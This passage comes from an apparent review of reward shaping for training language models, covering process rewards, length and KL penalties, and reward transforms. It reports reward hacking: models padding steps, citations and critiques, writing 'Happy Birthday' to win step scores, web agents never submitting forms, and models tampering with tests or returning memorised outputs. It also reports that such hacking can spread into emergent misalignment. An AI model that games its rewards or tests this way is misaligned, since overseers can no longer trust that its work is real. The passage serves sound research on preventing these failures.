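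They also tried Clip, which subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the correct answer loses 0.1 and the padded one loses 2. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. A correct answer earned 5 and each step earned at most 1.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Outcome only | 30.58% |
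| Outcome and raw step scores (after the first of five epochs) | 11.16% |
| Outcome and Clip | 30.30% |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.68% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. The best combination beat the outcome reward by 0.9 percentage points on this model. On five stronger models, the difference ranged from −0.4 to 0.7 points.

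### Progress judged by another model

Setlur and colleagues got better results from step rewards by measuring how much each step changes the chance of reaching a correct answer, rather than whether the step is correct. If a model would solve the problem 30 per cent of the time before a step and 50 per cent after it, the step earns 0.2.

The chance of success has to be that of a different model, called the prover. Using the chance of the model being trained would produce the same update as the outcome reward alone, because standard training methods already estimate how each step changes that chance. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so neither can be used to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

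One way to get a suitable prover is to give the trained model several attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.3. With 4 attempts, the chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, a larger increase than for a single attempt. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 0.97 to almost 1.

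Setlur and colleagues trained two versions of Google's Gemma model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Rewarding progress as well as the outcome raised accuracy by more than 7 per cent over rewarding the outcome alone, and made training about six times as sample-efficient. The smaller model was the better prover for both models, so a prover can help a model stronger than itself.

The link with potential-based shaping is looser than it looks. If the estimates of the prover's chance of success were exact, the last estimate would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total progress from any step to the end would then equal the outcome minus the chance of success before that step, so a learner that counted all later progress would only be receiving the outcome reward a second time.

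Setlur and colleagues' update avoids this by adding only a step's own progress to the outcome the model can expect after that step. A good step therefore gets credit even if the answer turns out wrong. This gives the model information that the outcome reward lacks, but the invariance theorem no longer covers the method, since a step that helps the prover may not help the model.

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier method, MRT, can reward a model for lowering its own chance of success and then recovering. MRT gives each part of an answer a bonus equal to the final outcome (1 for a correct answer) minus the chance of success when that part begins. If the chance is 0.6 and the answer turns out correct, the part gets 0.4. But if the model first writes something confusing that lowers the chance to 0.2, and still reaches the correct answer, the next part gets 0.8.

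### Judging an answer by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the failures of PRMs in training to the summing of step scores. They replace the sum with the lowest step score, which extra steps cannot raise. In the padding example, the correct answer then earns 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and the wrong one earns 0.5.

In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Training with the minimum score instead stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

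| Training reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores only, using the minimum | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, with outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for the second row, but the five scores in that row average 48.3. Most of the combined method's lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60. Cheng and colleagues also report results for the best saved version of each model, which tends to favour runs that peak and then decline.

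The clearer benefit of the outcome rewards was stability. With step scores alone, the model started hacking the reward at training step 270, even when the return was the minimum of those scores. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model (PRM) scores each step without using the later ones, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, but it also rewards a model for writing as little as possible that could be marked wrong. Checking the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent this hacking.

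The outcome check could also reward bad answers. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, some long, repetitive answers happened to end with the right number and earned the full outcome reward. Training collapsed within five updates after these answers first appeared.

### Padding in other forms

Models can pad their output with critiques as well as extra steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques that match human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. When the measure also took irrelevant points into account, the model eventually repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

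In most such cases, researchers can only estimate the true reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could calculate it. Fixed rules allow or block a request, and a program identifies exactly which facts about the request determined the decision. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain the decision by citing those facts. The true reward falls if the model omits relevant facts or cites irrelevant ones.

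One flawed reward measured only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite about eight facts when three mattered. Such an explanation has a perfect sufficiency score, but only three-eighths of its citations are relevant, so its true reward is about 0.55. By the end of training, the flawed reward had reached 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the true reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

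Word counts stayed unremarkable, so a length limit would not have caught this. The loss varied in size, but it was positive in all ten replication runs and clearly distinguishable from noise in seven.

Rewarding only the decision was safe but nearly useless. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and credits each one by how far its reward exceeds the group's average. The model almost always made the right decision, so its answers usually earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

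Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these problems before training. They wrote pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each reward scored the worse one higher. The sufficiency reward did so 21 per cent of the time, and the decision-only reward 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. A designer can run a similar test with a few padded answers, even without an exact measure of the truth.

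Models that act over many steps can also collect process rewards without finishing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. Giving process rewards only after a successful submission stops this, but an agent that has not yet succeeded then gets none, so the reward is sparse again. The book suggests always rewarding correct structure and safety, rewarding progress only when a program can verify it from the state of the page, and giving the remaining bonuses only when the agent reaches the goal.

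*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar failure in a video-editing agent. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward declined after update 30. Late in training, the agent gathered evidence with its tools but often stopped before giving a final result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. PIES also fades out its guidance so that only the objective shapes the final policy.

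Another approach is to penalise each known exploit. In one design in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), an answer loses 0.3 for repeating itself without reaching the exact answer and 0.5 for not presenting a final answer in the required form. But the total can't fall below zero, so an answer with 0.4 of partial credit and no final answer earns nothing whether or not it repeats itself. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit, and notes that reward hacking now affects models' written reasoning as well as their final answers.

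### Rewards and penalties for length

Designers sometimes want longer answers, because more reasoning can help, and sometimes shorter ones, because every token takes computing time. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model for longer reasoning about charts. The model padded its reasoning with line breaks or repeated the same step. The remedy was to introduce the length reward gradually.

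A length penalty has to be large to stop padding. In the example with step scores of 0.5, a penalty of 0.3 per step reduces the reward to 2.3 for the correct answer and 2 for the ten-step wrong one. But a wrong answer with 20 steps still gets a reward of 4, because each step adds a net 0.2. Only a penalty of at least 0.5 per step removes the incentive to pad, and it would also discourage any necessary step that the PRM scores below the penalty. In tests on artificially padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that those with repetition could score higher than the originals even with a length penalty.

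If the objective is accuracy alone, any length penalty is a deliberate departure from it. In SHAPE, Ai and colleagues build a length penalty into potential-based shaping. The potential is the share of short attempts that reach the right answer when the model has to finish at once. Ordinary shaping keeps the discount factor fixed, but SHAPE lowers it from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment of the answer gets longer. If a segment of the maximum length leaves the potential unchanged at 0.8, its shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08 before weighting. At a potential of 0.1, the penalty for the same length is only 0.01, so the model can still explore freely when it is far from a solution.

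The SHAPE paper acknowledges that its length penalty can change the best policy, but argues that a correct answer of any length still gets a higher reward than a wrong one. On three models, average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points compared with training on the outcome alone, while the number of tokens fell by 23 to 32 per cent. Training on a reward that differed from accuracy thus made the models more accurate, much as an internal reward helped Sorg's limited agents. SHAPE also rewards progress from one part to the next and gives extra weight to the tokens where the model was most uncertain, so the length penalty may not account for the whole gain.

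A designer who only wants a denser signal about length can avoid this departure. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a network to predict how much text is still to come and uses the prediction as a potential. The shaping rewards give the model earlier feedback on how its choices affect length, without adding a separate preference for short answers. The paper recommends freezing the network, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes during training.

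### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Most of these training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version. The usual objective, as Gao and colleagues write it, is the average of

reward − β log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

Here π(answer) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π₀(answer) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

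This too departs from the objective, even when the reward is perfect. The best policy under the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the starting model is right 20 per cent of the time, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and β is 0.5, the best policy is right only 65 per cent of the time.

The KL penalty, weighted by β, makes the trained model less likely to use rare exploits. Suppose almost all of the starting model's answers earn 1, but one in a million exploits the scorer and earns 3. With β = 0.2, the best policy uses the exploit about 2 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, it uses it more than 99 per cent of the time. The penalty would equally suppress a rare answer that deserved its 3.

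Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores whole answers. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but led a separate judge to choose the answers more often.

Their main proposal shapes the reward by transforming it rather than adding to it. They subtract the reward model's score for a reference answer, written by the starting model, from its score for the new answer. They then pass the difference d through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which lies between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. Raising d from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so the model gains little from extreme scores, where the reward model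 is least reliable.

The transformation preserves the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so the most successful exploit would still have the highest reward. It works by making that reward too small to outweigh the drift penalty. In the one-in-a-million example, ordinary answers would get a reward of 0.5 and the exploit 0.88. Even with β = 0.1, the best policy would use the exploit less than once in 20,000 answers.

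Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B in this way and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its answers with those of the starting model. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the trained model's answers 70.8 per cent of the time, after correcting for length. Training with the untransformed reward gave 0.1 per cent, and cutting off extreme scores at a moving limit gave 0 per cent, so that kind of bound wasn't enough.

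The comparison exaggerates the improvement in quality, because developers can stop training before a collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has only a limited effect on the best version reached during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so it matters less exactly when developers stop. In a further test of four models, Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear collapse even without the transformation.

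### Effects beyond the training task

If a boat in a video game learns to circle in a lagoon, the exploit affects only that game. A language model uses the same network for every task, so an exploit learned in one setting could affect its behaviour in others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises in this way.

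The most concerning wider effect is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined whether a model's beliefs about reward hacking can prevent this effect. The training set contained 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

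Before this training, the researchers fine-tuned some models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They reasoned that a model which sees exploits as acceptable has less reason to conclude from its own exploits that it is generally a bad actor. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

An instruction in the prompt had a stronger effect in *Countdown-Code* (2026), though on a different measure. Its models had to write an arithmetic expression that a test program would accept, but they could tamper with the test. During training, the researchers added an instruction about this loophole to the prompt, and two Qwen models exploited the loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the exploits almost disappeared. The behaviour had come to depend on the instruction,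 so a user who wrote something similar might bring it back. The researchers measured only whether the models repeated the exploit, not whether they misbehaved elsewhere.

Some of this behaviour may not come from any particular training reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in grid worlds where the visible reward omits a hidden safety objective. Without any training on these tasks, the models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden objective. Since the objective was hidden, the models may have failed to guess what the designer wanted rather than knowingly exploited the reward. Some behaviour that looked safe also came from misunderstanding the task, so a good safety score in one grid world may not carry over to another.
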